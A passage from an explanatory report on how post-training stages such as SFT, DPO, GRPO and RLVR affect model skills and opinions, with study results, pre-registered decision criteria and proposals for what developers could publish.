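- **Safety.** Tests should cover harmful answers, attempts to trick the model, and refusals of harmless requests.

Length needs special care in the human comparison. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) shows how easily it can mislead DPO. Flipping 40% of labels at random lowered the accuracy of the trained model's preferences from 63.3% to 57.0%, while flipping only 10% according to length lowered it to 51.7%. One way to adjust for length is to fit

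$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma(\alpha+\gamma d)$$

where $d$ is the logarithm of A's length divided by B's, $\gamma$ measures how much raters favour longer answers, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is the estimated win rate at equal length. Suppose A's answers are twice as long and win 65% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, A would win about 57% at equal length. The skill tests shouldn't have this adjustment, because a model that writes out its working may be longer and more often right for the same reason.

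### Results that would support or refute the claim

Researchers should publish their criteria before training anything. These thresholds are one possible choice, applied to the average effects on held-out tests of skill:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| SFT adds at least four times as much as preference training with human labels, at both sizes | The claim is right |
| Preference training with human labels adds at least half as much as SFT, and human labels beat both random and AI labels | The claim is wrong |
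| Preference training adds at least half as much as SFT, but AI labels do as well as human ones | Preference training matters, but the labels needn't come from people |
| Preference training helps, but random labels do as well as human ones | The gain comes from the procedure, and human judgement adds nothing |
| SFT and preference training change places with the order, the size or the presence of RLVR | There is no single answer |

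"As well" should mean that the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within one point of zero. A small experiment that merely fails to find a difference would not qualify. The last row should take priority over the others, because an average over paths with different results doesn't describe any of them.

Some results would fall between the rows. In the dynamic programming study, SFT added about three times as much as DPO on average, which is too little for the first conclusion and too much for the second. A result like that would support the weaker claim that examples matter more.

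### Five paths through opinion data

The nearest existing design is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, from October 2026. It trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. The share of training examples that followed one group's answers varied from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. SFT, DPO and GRPO all used the same questions and mixtures, and a study of skills would need the same kind of matching.

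They then measured how far each model exaggerated the mixture. If 70% of the examples followed one group and the model sided with that group 85% of the time, the amplification was 15 points. These are averages over the three models and three pairs of groups, calculated from the published scores:

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
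| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The last two paths run the same stages in a different order, yet one amplified the mixture three times as much as the other on covered questions. The researchers suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that most of its eight sampled answers in GRPO are the same, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

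A preference could be hard to remove even when amplification was low. In a further test, the researchers started from 33 SFT checkpoints with different leanings and tried every mixture in the final stage. A second round of SFT could bring all 33 back to an even balance. DPO followed by GRPO failed to do so for 17, and GRPO followed by DPO failed for 10.

These results are about values because the questions have no correct answers. A model that moves from 60% to 80% agreement with Democrats has changed its opinions without becoming more capable. Scores on eight ordinary benchmarks showed no consistent relationship with the opinion mixture. The Llama model's GSM8K score fell from 49.7% to between 39.8% and 42.4% after training without written reasoning, but the training data contained no mathematics, so the drop doesn't show how well each stage teaches mathematics.

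Every path also starts with SFT. The base models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers couldn't measure their opinions and needed SFT to teach them the answer format. The study therefore covers four of the eight combinations, one of them in two orders, and can't measure SFT's share.

### Forecasts from base and final models

For most commercial models, outsiders can't even compare adjacent stages. Merrill, Lee and Karger ran into this problem with Meta's Llama 3.1 in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026). They gave the base and final versions the rising part of 100 simulated epidemics, as plain numbers, and had them continue each series for 210 steps. In the simulations, a public health measure eventually brought cases down.

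The final models did much worse. Post-training made the error at least ten times as large for 41% of the epidemics at 70 billion parameters and for 63% at 405 billion. The median increase was 1.19-fold for the smaller model and 34-fold for the larger one. Post-training made little or no difference on series that grew in a straight line. The final models apparently extended exponential growth much further than the base models did.

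We don't know which stage caused this. Demonstrations may have taught the models to continue a pattern confidently, or raters may have preferred confident answers. The paper's tables label the change "RLHF", but Merrill and colleagues explain that it also includes instruction tuning, safety filtering and formatting work, and that Meta released no intermediate checkpoints. With a checkpoint from just after SFT, they could have rerun the same 100 series and measured how much of the damage arose before and after that point. Their prompts also contained only numbers, without the chat format used to train the final models, so some of the damage may come from the mismatch.

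### What developers could publish

A developer could publish a table of scores after each stage with almost no extra work, since its staff almost certainly ran such tests to choose checkpoints. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on a family of Arabic-centred models with up to 375 billion parameters, gives results for its preference stage and for RLVR. The preference stage was meant only to stop the repetition loops that SFT had caused.

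Frontier developers could also publish:

- the number of training items in each stage, by subject;
- how many of the answers and verdicts came from people, from language models and from programs;
- the results of runs that left out a stage or a dataset;
- the variation between repeated runs;
- pass@k before and after each stage.

OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left the training method out of its GPT-4 report. Both are serious reasons, but mainly for withholding weights and data. A rival could continue training from a released checkpoint, and a checkpoint from before safety training might help people with dangerous requests. Contracts with data suppliers may also require secrecy. From a table of scores, rivals could learn which stages are worth paying for, which has some commercial value, but they could hardly copy the model.

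A more practical obstacle is that some developers have no separate training stages to report. Yang notes that modern post-training often alternates between methods, so there may be no single checkpoint "after SFT". Such a developer could still repeat its recipe on a small model without the human preference labels and publish the difference in results.
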